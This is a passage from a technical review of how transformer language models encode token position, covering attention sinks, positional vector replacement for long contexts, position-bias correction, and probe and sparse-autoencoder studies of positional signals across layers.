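Dong and colleagues also removed positional vectors from the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes. The attention sinks then largely disappeared in both TL-NoPE and TL-RoPE. In TL-NoPE, attention also stopped declining with distance. They report attention maps for this test but no perplexity, so they did not measure how removing the vectors affected the predictions.

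### Why deleting less did more damage

Deleting the entire positional vector doubled TL-RoPE's perplexity, but deleting only the positional basis, which is part of that vector, raised it above 1,000. Deleting the basis also did more harm than deleting the whole vector in three other RoPE models, Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B. If the harm came from losing the information in the basis, deleting the whole vector should have been at least as bad.

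The likely explanation is what each deletion leaves in the value. Removing the positional vector leaves only the context component, while removing the basis leaves the context component plus the mean vector. The mean vector is an average over all positions, nearly all of them ordinary, so removing the basis gives the first tokens the average value of an ordinary token.

That is harmful because the first token is usually an attention sink. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*. The sink's value vector was typically a third to a tenth as long as others in the same head. A sink can therefore receive a large share of attention and add almost nothing to the output. If its value vector were of ordinary length, it would add the same unwanted vector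 to every later token.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) provides further evidence that models don't need the sink's value. Its models had an extra slot in each attention head, with a trainable key and a value fixed at zero. The sink moved to that slot, and the models performed about as well as normal ones.

A rough calculation shows how much the two deletions differ. Let an ordinary value vector have length 1. Mudarisov and colleagues report a median cosine of about 0.1 between ordinary values in Llama and Mistral, so the average of many such vectors has a length of about $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32. Let the sink's value have length 0.15 and a cosine of −0.15 with ordinary values, which is within the range they found. Deleting the sink's whole value changes it by 0.15. Replacing it with the average changes it by

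$$\sqrt{0.1 + 0.15^2 + 2(0.15)(0.15)} \approx 0.41$$

which is 2.7 times as much. That factor alone may not account for a perplexity above 1,000, but the error recurs across heads and layers, and within each head it points the same way for every later token.

The choice of replacement matters in other experiments too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier test on a few extremely large coordinates that appear in some hidden states. Setting them to zero severely damaged the model, but setting them to their average over many inputs did little harm. How far zero is from the normal value varies from case to case, so the figures above 1,000 for the RoPE models are weak evidence of how much these models need positional information. The results for the whole positional vector are better evidence.

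In Yi-9B, deleting the whole value of the first tokens raised perplexity only to 8.03, but deleting the positional vector alone raised it to 37.92, and deleting the context component alone raised it to 42.27. The two parts must therefore largely cancel, which would happen if the sink fell on different tokens in different texts. Suppose the value at position 2 is 0 in half of all texts, where that token is the sink, and 2 in the other half. The positional part is the average, 1, so the sink's value of 0 splits into a positional part of 1 and a context component of −1. Deleting either part leaves a value of 1 or −1 where the model normally has 0, while deleting both leaves the value at 0.

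Dong and colleagues infer from these results that larger models are more attuned to context and depend less on positional vectors. Cancellation could explain Yi-9B's figures even if there is no such difference. It might also explain Llama-3-8B's, since deleting that model's whole value also did slightly less harm than deleting either part.

### Replacing unfamiliar positional vectors with familiar ones

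Dong and colleagues' strongest causal experiment replaces positional vectors instead of deleting them. The method, positional vector replacement, is meant for models without position encoding:

1. Measure the positional vectors at one early layer, both inside and beyond the context window.
2. Stretch the vectors from inside the window over a longer range by linear interpolation. With a ratio of 2, position 4,000 receives roughly the vector that belonged to position 2,000.
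3. Run the model on a new text up to the chosen layer and subtract each token's positional vector from its hidden state.
4. Multiply the stretched vector for that position by a factor $\alpha$ and add it.
5. Run the remaining layers as usual.

The first four tokens keep their original vectors. For every other token, the new hidden state is

$$\hat h_t = h_t - p_t + \alpha\,\hat p_t$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the stretched vector. The context component is the same before and after the replacement.

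Dong and colleagues chose the layer by trying each one in TL-NoPE on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and layer 4 gave the lowest perplexity. They added the factor $\alpha$ because the stretch shrinks in later layers. Stretching the positional vectors by 4 at layer 4 stretched those in later layers by less than 4, so the furthest positions could still fall outside the familiar range. A larger $\alpha$ reduced this shrinkage.

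The table compares the method with attention scaling, which multiplies every attention score by a constant before the softmax. The figures are TL-NoPE's perplexity on PG-19. Dong and colleagues give no results for the first replacement setting beyond 4,000 tokens.

| Length in tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 11.92 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 |
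| Replacement, ratio 2, $\alpha$ = 1.1 | 13.54 | 15.58 | – | – |
| Replacement, ratio 5, $\alpha$ = 1.3 | 28.15 | 47.65 | 49.79 | 73.79 |
| Attention scaling by 1.2 | 17.03 | 17.05 | 54.26 | above 1,000 |
| Attention scaling by 1.3 | 32.07 | 43.84 | 51.50 | 46.59 |

At 4,000 tokens, replacement removed at least about 94% of the extra loss. Inside the window, it raised the loss by 0.13 nats, compared with 0.36 for attention scaling by 1.2. Replacement did not change the weights or the context components at layer 4, so the result at 4,000 tokens is strong evidence that unfamiliar positional vectors in the early layers cause most of TL-NoPE's failure at that length.

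The method worked about as well on TL-NoPE-new, where it reduced perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 110.7 to 29.5. Attention scaling did slightly better, at 27.3. The best $\alpha$ was 0.8, although the method's description calls for at least 1. $\alpha$ therefore seems to need tuning for each model, and the explanation about shrinking stretch may be incomplete.

A useful control would give all late positions the same positional vector from the range seen in training, for example that of position 1,500. If perplexity fell just as far, the model would need only a vector like those it was trained on. If it fell much less, the model would also need different vectors for different late positions.

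### Repairing attention without touching the hidden states

Attention scaling produces a similar improvement in a different way. Dong and colleagues also tried a narrower version, sharpening only the attention scores between the first tokens and the rest. This gave TL-NoPE a perplexity of 9.82 on RedPajama at 4,096 tokens, compared with 8.95 when they sharpened all the scores. Its normal level is 7.53. Much of the improvement therefore comes from restoring the influence of the first tokens, which fits the finding that later tokens get their positional information from them.

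Wang and colleagues found that attention scaling does not help a RoPE model. With factors from 0.8 to 1.4, attention began to spread out at almost the same length as before. They also tried the stronger scaling only at positions past the window, and it did no better than scaling everywhere. They guess that when attention at earlier positions is too diffuse, those tokens form states that later tokens can't focus on. If so, the failure at position 4,000 depends partly on the hidden states of many earlier tokens, not just on the positional vector there.

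Because attention heads differ in how widely they spread their attention, Wang and colleagues also learned a separate factor for each of their model's 704 heads. With these factors, perplexity on PG-19 was 30.4 at 16,000 tokens, eight times the training length, compared with 198.8 for the best uniform factor they report. However, perplexity at 2,000 tokens rose from 14.6 to 18.3.

More recent interventions also act inside attention. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed the explicit position encoding from trained models and briefly retrained them. The models could then handle longer texts without any training on long ones. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) describes a much smaller change that shifted the keys of worked examples in a prompt by 16 or 128 positions while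 holding the values and the current query fixed. On one task, the gap between the logits that decide the answer changed by only 0.06 on average. Moderate errors in position can thus have little effect, at least when limited to a few tokens at one layer.

### Rescaling one coordinate that tracks position

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) edited a much smaller positional component, a single coordinate of the hidden state. They wanted to reduce position bias, which means that a model's accuracy depends on where the key information is in the input. Models often do worse when that information is in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle".

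To find coordinates that track position, the researchers averaged the hidden states at each position over 2,000 random strings. Each average is a positional vector in the sense used here. In every model they examined, some coordinates of this vector rose or fell steadily with position, such as coordinate 213 in Mistral-7B.

The information in that coordinate comes mainly from the causal mask. When Yu and colleagues prevented tokens 400 to 600 from attending to the 400 tokens before them, the coordinate changed sharply at those tokens. Lowering the same tokens' RoPE positions by 200 changed it only slightly.

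They then tested whether the coordinate influences attention. The prompt listed 50 random key-value pairs and asked for the value of the 26th key. Subtracting 0.3 from coordinate 213 at the tokens of one pair, in layers 15 to 20, raised the attention to that pair above the attention to the first pair in the list. This happened for both the 26th pair and the irrelevant 36th pair, so the coordinate can attract attention to a pair whether or not that pair is useful.

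The method for reducing position bias multiplies one such coordinate by a factor below 1, often 0 or −1, in the middle layers. The scaled states are used only to compute the last token's attention weights, so the values and every other token's attention stay the same. Yu and colleagues chose this restriction by trial and error, because scaling the coordinate everywhere made the models unstable. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on retrieving one value from a list of 140 pairs.

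| | Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −1 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | −1 | 71.0 | 53.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0 | 20.0 | 31.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0 | 62.2 | 73.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 82.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.2 | 79.6 | 92.5 |
| MPT 30B | 0 | 50.7 | 65.9 |

Six of the eight models improved, by up to 15.2 percentage points, but Llama 2 13B became much worse. The gains came mostly when the key information was in the middle or at the end of the list. When it was at the start, accuracy in Llama 2 7B fell from 77.6% to 63.6%. In a second task, the models answered questions from 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The largest average gain on this task was in Llama 2 7B, from 31.3% to 40.6%.

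These results probably overstate the general benefit. Yu and colleagues chose the coordinate for each model by testing candidates on 100 examples of the same retrieval task. On LongBench, a broader set of 16 long-text tasks, no model's average score rose by more than 1.3 points. Yu and colleagues also note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are already nearly perfect at such retrieval tasks.

Position bias is easy to confuse with the effect that the vocabulary projection is supposed to detect. The projection concerns the position of the token from which the model makes its prediction, which in the retrieval task is always the last token of the prompt. Moving the key information from the start of the list to the middle does not change the last token's position, so its positional vector stays essentially the same. The vector's direct effect on the logits would also stay the same, so it could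 not explain why accuracy changes.

### Direct effects and effects through attention

Because a transformer adds each layer's update to a running sum, it's possible to separate the two routes exactly. Suppose an intervention adds a vector $\delta$ to a hidden state at layer $l$. The new final hidden state is

$$\tilde h^L = h^L + \delta + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \Delta F^k$$

where $\Delta F^k$ is the change that the intervention causes in layer $k$'s update. The total effect is the change in the logits when the model computes everything to the right of $h^L$. The direct effect is the change when only $\delta$ reaches the output step:

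$$\text{direct effect} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^L + \delta) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^L)$$

For example, an edit to the hidden state at layer 4 might lower the correct word's logit by 3, while adding the same change to the final hidden state lowers it by only 0.2. Nearly all of the drop would then come from later layers behaving differently, such as by attending to the wrong words.

This formula recomputes the scale of the final normalisation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) approximates the direct effect by holding that scale constant, which leaves out any flattening of the prediction that occurs when the hidden state has a larger norm.

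*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that projecting a vector onto the vocabulary measures only its direct effect. Interventions on positional components instead measure total effects. In TL-NoPE, for instance, the replaced vectors at layer 4 pass through 18 more layers and can affect the output of each one. Yu and colleagues' method has no direct effect, because the altered states are used only to compute attention weights.

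Tests that vary position without editing any hidden state have the same limitation. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) reports an experiment in which a RoPE model processed the same token at 64 positions. The token's hidden states grew further apart with each layer, and the model's output probabilities depended on position. This is also a total effect, because the differences built up in attention before they reached the output.

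The direct effect of position could still be large. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied attention heads that help a model continue sequences such as days of the week, and concluded that their direct effect on the output was larger than their effect through later layers. Which effect is larger depends on the component, so researchers would have to measure both for positional vectors.

### A test at the final layer

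The missing experiment is the swap outlined in the discussion of the output weights. It would replace the positional part of working states at position 1,500 with that of position 3,000, after the last layer, so the change could not affect attention. The reverse swap would be just as useful. It would give failing states at position 3,000 the positional vector of position 1,500, and the change in loss would measure how much of the failure a familiar vector can repair.

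Deleting the whole positional vector would raise the loss even if position had no effect, because the vector includes the mean vector, which probably carries much of the model's preference for common words. An investigator should therefore subtract only the positional basis, which leaves the mean in place. This has no such advantage in the value vectors of the first tokens, where the mean is far from the sink's normal value.

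Random vectors of the same length are not a sufficient control for either swap. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and *DecodeShare* (2026) warns that removing any high-variance part of them can do harm, regardless of the information it holds. Its controls therefore match the number of dimensions and the amount of variance removed. For positional vectors, a good equivalent would be to take the difference between two texts' context components at the same position and rescale it to the length of the difference between the two positional vectors.

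The repair could also separate the cause of the failure from its symptoms, if an investigator combined it with replacement at layer 4:

1. Run the model on long texts without any repair and average the final hidden states at each position.
2. Run it again with positional vector replacement at layer 4, and average the final hidden states again.
3. In the unrepaired run, swap in the final positional vectors from the repaired run.
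4. In the repaired run, swap in the final positional vectors from the unrepaired run.

If perplexity stayed near 1,000 in step 3 and near 15.58 in step 4, the final positional vectors would hardly matter, and the repair would work almost entirely through later attention. If step 4 ruined the predictions again, the final positional vectors would be seriously damaging the predictions through the output matrix, even if faulty attention had produced those vectors.

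An investigator can also estimate an upper bound on the direct effect. If the normalisation scale is frozen and similar across texts, swapping positional vectors adds nearly the same set of numbers to the logits of every text at that position. They could therefore train the best possible set of logit corrections for positions around 3,000, one per vocabulary token, and test it on new texts. If these corrections lowered the loss by only 0.1 nats, no swap of positional vectors could lower it much more through the direct effect.

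The GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues released avoid the problem of scale but can't run beyond their context window, so they could be used only for swaps between positions inside it. Llama-3-8B and Yi-9B can run beyond their windows, but both use RoPE, which positional vector replacement is not designed for. The four-step comparison would require a model without position encoding, such as TL-NoPE.

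No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made the final-layer swap. In the closest work, *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained a six-layer network to fill in missing words, with 48 coordinates for absolute position and 720 for meaning. The two parts interact inside the network, but the model computes vocabulary scores from only the 720 meaning coordinates. It averaged 0.78 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 0.79 for similar models with RoPE or ordinary learned embeddings.

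So a network can do well on such tests without a separate positional part in its output step. This is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because Lequeu and colleagues trained the network that way from the start, on inputs of at most 512 tokens, and it processes text in both directions. Its 720 coordinates also retained some positional information, which could have affected the predictions.

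## How much positional information reaches the final layer

A positional vector can change the logits directly only if it is still in the hidden state after the last layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the positional part fades only when a later layer cancels it or when other additions become much larger. Studies seem to disagree about whether this happens. In GPT-2 and several encoders, the positional signal is strong in the early layers and weak in the last one. But *Short Data, Long Context* reports that in one large model, hidden states for the same text at different positions grow further apart with each layer.

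### GPT-2's last layers

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* lists the last few layers as an exception to its findings. Song and Zhong note that the positional basis may collapse into fewer dimensions there, and that the final layer typically has no significant positional component. They think the model probably no longer needs positional information by then, because the final hidden state feeds directly into the loss.

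An appendix gives the relative size of the positional basis at each layer, measured as before along the strongest direction of each set of vectors. The table shows selected layers for OpenWebText. It includes BERT, an encoder, which reads text in both directions and learns by filling in missing words.

| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.974 | 0.631 | 0.480 | 0.075 |
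| BERT | 0.465 | 0.877 | 0.953 | 0.777 | 0.658 | 0.596 |
| BLOOM | 0.012 | 0.315 | 0.264 | 0.392 | 0.575 | 0.589 |
| Llama 2 | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.148 |

Squaring the ratio gives a ratio of variances. In GPT-2, the strongest positional direction has 95% as much variance as the strongest direction overall at layer 8, but only 0.6% as much at layer 12. The final-layer ratio, before squaring, is also low on WikiText (0.110) and on computer code (0.123).

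This collapse may be specific to GPT-2. BERT's ratio falls much less, BLOOM's rises and Llama 2's hardly changes. GPT-2 and BERT have 12 layers, so the last column is their final layer. BLOOM has 24 layers in the version tested and Llama 2 has 32, so if the column labels are actual layer numbers, the table doesn't include their final layers.

The ratio may fall because the text-dependent part outgrows the positional part, even if the positional part doesn't shrink. When Song and Zhong ran GPT-2 on random tokens, its hidden states were about 110 times as long at the last layer as at layer 0. But the prediction depends on the relative size of the two parts, because the final normalisation rescales the whole state. If the output matrix amplified the strongest positional and text-dependent directions equally, and text typically moved some token's logit by 3, position would move it by about 0.2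 and change the token's odds by 25%. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the output matrix amplifies some directions far more than others.

The positional variation that remains in GPT-2 is mostly along one direction, which accounts for 45% of the squared length of the positional basis at layer 11 and 67% at layer 12. On code, it accounts for 90% at layer 12. Inside the context window, position would then mostly raise and lower a single pattern of tokens, which an investigator could read from one list.

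### Outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) also found that BERT loses some positional information in its higher layers. Linear probes trained to predict a token's position from the hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, were almost perfectly accurate in the lowest three layers. Accuracy then declined gradually, and RoBERTa's higher layers kept more positional information than BERT's.

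A few coordinates that Luo and colleagues link to position stay extreme in every layer. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of the hidden states they examined. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every state, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88%. These coordinates also contributed most to the probes' predictions. When the researchers trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position embeddings, only the version with them developed an outlier coordinate.

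However, the outlier coordinates may hold little information about position. A coordinate that is equally extreme at every position can't distinguish one position from another. Splitting the hidden state puts that coordinate's constant value in the mean vector and leaves it out of the positional basis.

The measure of contribution has a similar problem. Luo and colleagues multiplied each coordinate's value by the probe's weight for it, and their probes had no constant term. A coordinate with nearly the same large value in every state can act as that constant. It would help shift the probe's predictions towards low positions, which are more common because few sentences reach fifty words. The coordinate would then get a high contribution score without carrying any information about the particular token.

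The training experiment is better evidence that the outliers originate in position embeddings, but training without those embeddings also made the model much worse. An encoder can't use word order without them, and RoBERTa's perplexity rose from 4.3 to 354.0. A model that poor might lack outliers for other reasons.

### Neurons that fire at particular positions

Instead of asking what a hidden state contains, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that add positional information to it. They studied OPT, a family of decoder-only models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and explicit position embeddings. Each feed-forward neuron in OPT either outputs zero or fires, so the researchers could count how often it fired at each of 2,048 positions. They then computed the mutual information between firing and position:

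$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

where $f_t$ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $t$, and $f$ is the average of $f_t$ over all positions. The result is zero if the neuron fires equally often everywhere. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that fires on 34% of tokens in the first half of the window and 66% in the second half would just qualify.

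Many positional neurons were far more selective than that. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fired only in certain ranges of positions, and together they covered the whole window. Larger models had fewer neurons this precise and seemed to track absolute position less closely. The researchers also found positional neurons in a 125-million-parameter model they trained without position encoding, which fits Haviv and colleagues' finding that such models learn position anyway.

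Positional neurons were concentrated in two stages, one in roughly the first third of the layers and another in the rest. Their patterns were weaker in the second stage. Voita and colleagues suggest that models use position first to detect short, shallow patterns and later to draw on longer contexts.

The vectors that strongly positional neurons add to the hidden state did not seem to encode meaningful distributions over the vocabulary. This is some evidence that the neurons act through later layers rather than by promoting particular tokens, but the paper gives no figures for it. The neurons' locations also don't show how much positional information reaches the final layer, because a vector added at layer 3 stays in the hidden state until something cancels it, even if no later neuron responds to position.

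### Positional features in Gemma 2

More recent work looks for directions in the hidden state instead of single neurons, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to describe each hidden state as a sum of a few features. Its encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a long list $f$ of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

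$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a non-linear function that sets most latents to zero. Each latent's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed direction in the hidden state. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines the latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Google's Gemma 2 2B. A latent that tracks position could well be among them, since every token has a position. To find such latents, the researchers measured how far the hidden states extended along each latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They then correlated this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input, and counted a latent as positional if any of the three rank correlations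 was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the input were present throughout the model.

The positional vector reflects only distance from the start of the input. Sentences begin and end at different places in different texts, so averaging hidden states at position 500 across texts mixes sentence beginnings, middles and ends. The positional features that fade after the early layers of Gemma 2 are therefore mostly ones that the vocabulary projection would not measure. The strength of the other features at the final layer is harder to judge, because a rank correlation shows whether a quantity rises or falls with position but not by how much.

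Other kinds of latent dominate at the last layer. About 20% of the frequently active latents there raise or lower the logits of tokens that share a first letter. Another 40% or so respond to the hidden state's components along the ten directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair of latents in this second group, the model's predictions became more confident. The effect was much smaller when they froze the scale of the final normalisation, so the pair acts largely through that scale, like the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found.

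Sun and colleagues do not report any latent that both tracks position and lies along these weakly amplified directions. A positional signal there could flatten predictions without changing the positional logits much. A few latents fit two of their categories, but most of those overlaps were of other kinds. More than half of the frequently active latents remain unexplained, so the lack of a reported example is only weak evidence against such a signal.

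### The same text at 64 positions

*Short Data, Long Context* tries to isolate position by holding the text constant. The paper is mainly about distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's output probabilities. To find out whether these probabilities carry information about position, the researchers tested Llama-4 Scout, a 48-layer Meta model that alternates between layers with RoPE and layers without position encoding.

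The input was a block of 2,048 tokens repeated 64 times. The researchers took the hidden state of the last token before the end marker in each copy and compared it with the one from the first copy. The cosine similarity fell further with each layer, but it did not fall steadily with distance.

The evidence that these differences reach the logits is thin. A chart shows the ten most likely next tokens in each copy, but only for one token in one text. Mostly the same ten tokens appear in every copy, while their order and probabilities vary. The researchers report no measure of the size of this change, such as a KL divergence, and they describe the evidence as correlational.

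The researchers also wrongly attribute all differences between copies to RoPE. RoPE makes attention scores depend only on the distance between two tokens, and distances within a copy are the same in all 64. If each copy could attend only to itself, RoPE would produce the same hidden states in every copy, apart from rounding errors, so the differences must have another source.

The paper doesn't mention whether copies can attend to one another when it describes the setup, but it later states that the segments do not. If the 64th copy could attend to the 63 before it, it would differ from the first copy in context as well as position. The copies' hidden states would then drift apart with depth, as each layer brought in more from the earlier copies. Using the first copy as the reference would make this worse, because it is the only one with nothing before it.

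A better design would place the same passage after unrelated texts of different lengths and average over many such texts. The effects of the preceding content would then cancel out, leaving the effect of length and position.

### Training a network to predict words from its positional coordinates

Lequeu and colleagues could test why position fades because their encoder has separate coordinates for position and meaning. They first compared this encoder with three ordinary six-layer encoders, using linear probes to predict each token's position in 512-token documents. The table shows the share of the variance in position that the probes explained ($R^2$).

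| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position embeddings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Learned bias for relative distance | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Separated, position coordinates | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | – |
| Separated, meaning coordinates | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

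With learned position embeddings, position stays easy to read from the hidden states through the fifth layer and then largely disappears. An $R^2$ of 0.82 means a typical error of 63 tokens. The last layer's $R^2$ of 0.24 means an error of 129 tokens, not much better than the 148 from always guessing the middle of the document. The paper's text gives 0.34 for the last layer instead of 0.24, but the drop is large either way.

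Lequeu and colleagues suspected that the training objective was responsible, because the last layer's output is used to predict words. They trained a second version of the separated network, identical except that it computed the vocabulary scores from both the positional and the meaning coordinates. The probes gave similar results in both versions through the fifth layer. At the sixth, position became much harder to read from the positional coordinates, but only in the second version. The paper shows this drop in a chart but doesn't give the numbers.

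This is better evidence than a comparison of existing models, because the two networks differed only in which coordinates the word-prediction objective used. It doesn't show that a network would keep position in its last layer if position were useful there. In the first version, nothing uses the last layer's positional output, so training never adjusts it, and position probably passes through. The experiment also leaves open whether training cancelled the positional signal or obscured it by filling the positional coordinates with information about words.

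Lequeu and colleagues also probed for how far through its sentence each token was. In the last layer of the three ordinary encoders, $R^2$ was 0.46–0.50, much higher than for position in the document. This suggests that the last layer keeps positional information when that information helps to predict words, which makes sense because a word's place in its sentence is a strong clue to what kind of word it is. But like the sentence latents in Gemma 2, this information depends on where the punctuation falls, so it mostly averages out of the positional vector.

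We don't know whether the same thing happens in decoder-only models. Training them to predict words should also reduce the effect of irrelevant positional signals on the logits. But the causal mask gives every layer another source of positional information, and the researchers chose encoders partly to avoid this complication.

### Why the signal fades in some studies and grows in others

The results disagree partly because the models' hidden states start with different amounts of positional information. GPT-2, BERT and the encoder with learned embeddings add position to the hidden state before the first layer, so position starts as a large part of the state and can shrink considerably in later layers. In Llama-4 Scout, the embeddings of the 64 copies are identical, so their similarity starts at its maximum and can only fall.

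The studies also measure different things. A positional vector includes only the average effect of position over texts, and a linear probe also depends on effects that are consistent between texts. A comparison between copies of one text includes every difference between them. Suppose moving a passage raises some coordinate by 5 in half of all texts and lowers it by 5 in the other half. Any two copies of the same text then differ by 5, but the effect cancels out of the positional vector and a linear probe can't detect it. Such effects probably become more common in later layers, after attention has combined position with content many times, so the differences between copies can grow while the positional vector fades.

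Architecture and input length may also matter. The clearest losses are in encoders and GPT-2, on inputs of at most 512 tokens. Among decoder-only models without learned position embeddings, BLOOM's ratio rises over the later layers in the table, and Gemma 2 has latents that track distance from the start throughout the model. The repeated text was 131,072 tokens long, so small effects had many more tokens over which to build up.

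Positional logits depend only on the part of the effect that is consistent across texts. The growing differences in Llama-4 Scout are therefore not evidence of large positional logits, although they could still affect individual predictions. GPT-2's ratio of 0.075 is more relevant, and it fits the finding by Dong and colleagues that the logits hardly change between positions inside the window. None of these studies tested a model beyond the window, so a positional part that is tiny at the last layer in normal use could still become large when the model fails there.

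### Information that a probe can read but the output matrix can't

Counting was the earlier example of information that a probe can read but the model fails to output. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* also reports how closely the output matrix aligns with that information. A count, such as the number of cats a passage mentions, is a different quantity from token position, but the same distinction between what a probe can read and what the model outputs applies to both.

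In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, a linear probe recovered the count from the average hidden state of the tokens naming the items, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. The logit lens, applied to the same averages and choosing among the numbers from 1 to 20, was right at most 23.4% of the time at any layer. At the last prompt token, from which the model makes its prediction, the lens's accuracy peaked at 41.6% and was 38.6% in the final layer.

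The direction that the probe reads is almost at right angles to the output matrix's rows for number tokens. The cosine between them averaged 0.016 and never exceeded 0.032, compared with about 0.013 for random directions and up to 0.115 for a probe for the model's next output token. Retraining only the nine output rows for the digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the answer had to be a digit, so the final hidden state contained usable information about the count that the original rows did not extract. The retrained model still never gave the right answer when it could generate text freely, so the output rows were not the only cause of the errors.

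The paper's explanation for the mismatch also applies to position. Training moves each token's output row towards the average hidden state that comes before that token. Digits mostly occur in places such as dates and lists, so this average has little to do with counting. Training text cut at arbitrary points has much the same mix of words at every position, so training would do little to align any output row with a direction that encodes position.

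But a probe's direction can misrepresent how position affects the logits. Suppose position shifts two coordinates of the hidden state equally, and the second coordinate also varies a lot with the text. A good probe for position will put most of its weight on the first coordinate. If a token's output row is nonzero only in the second, its cosine with the probe is near zero, yet position still shifts the token's logit.

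The direction in which the average hidden state moves is a better guide, and the positional basis also measures it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* checks this direction for counts, using differences between average states in the last five layers. The cosine between these differences and the number rows was 0.038. The paper treats this as close to random, but it is about three times the random level.

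A cosine this small can still matter if the vector is long. The average output row in Qwen3-8B has a length of 1.64. If the average state moved a distance of 10 between two positions, a cosine of 0.038 with a row of that length would raise the token's logit by 0.62 and its odds by 86% against a token whose logit stayed the same.
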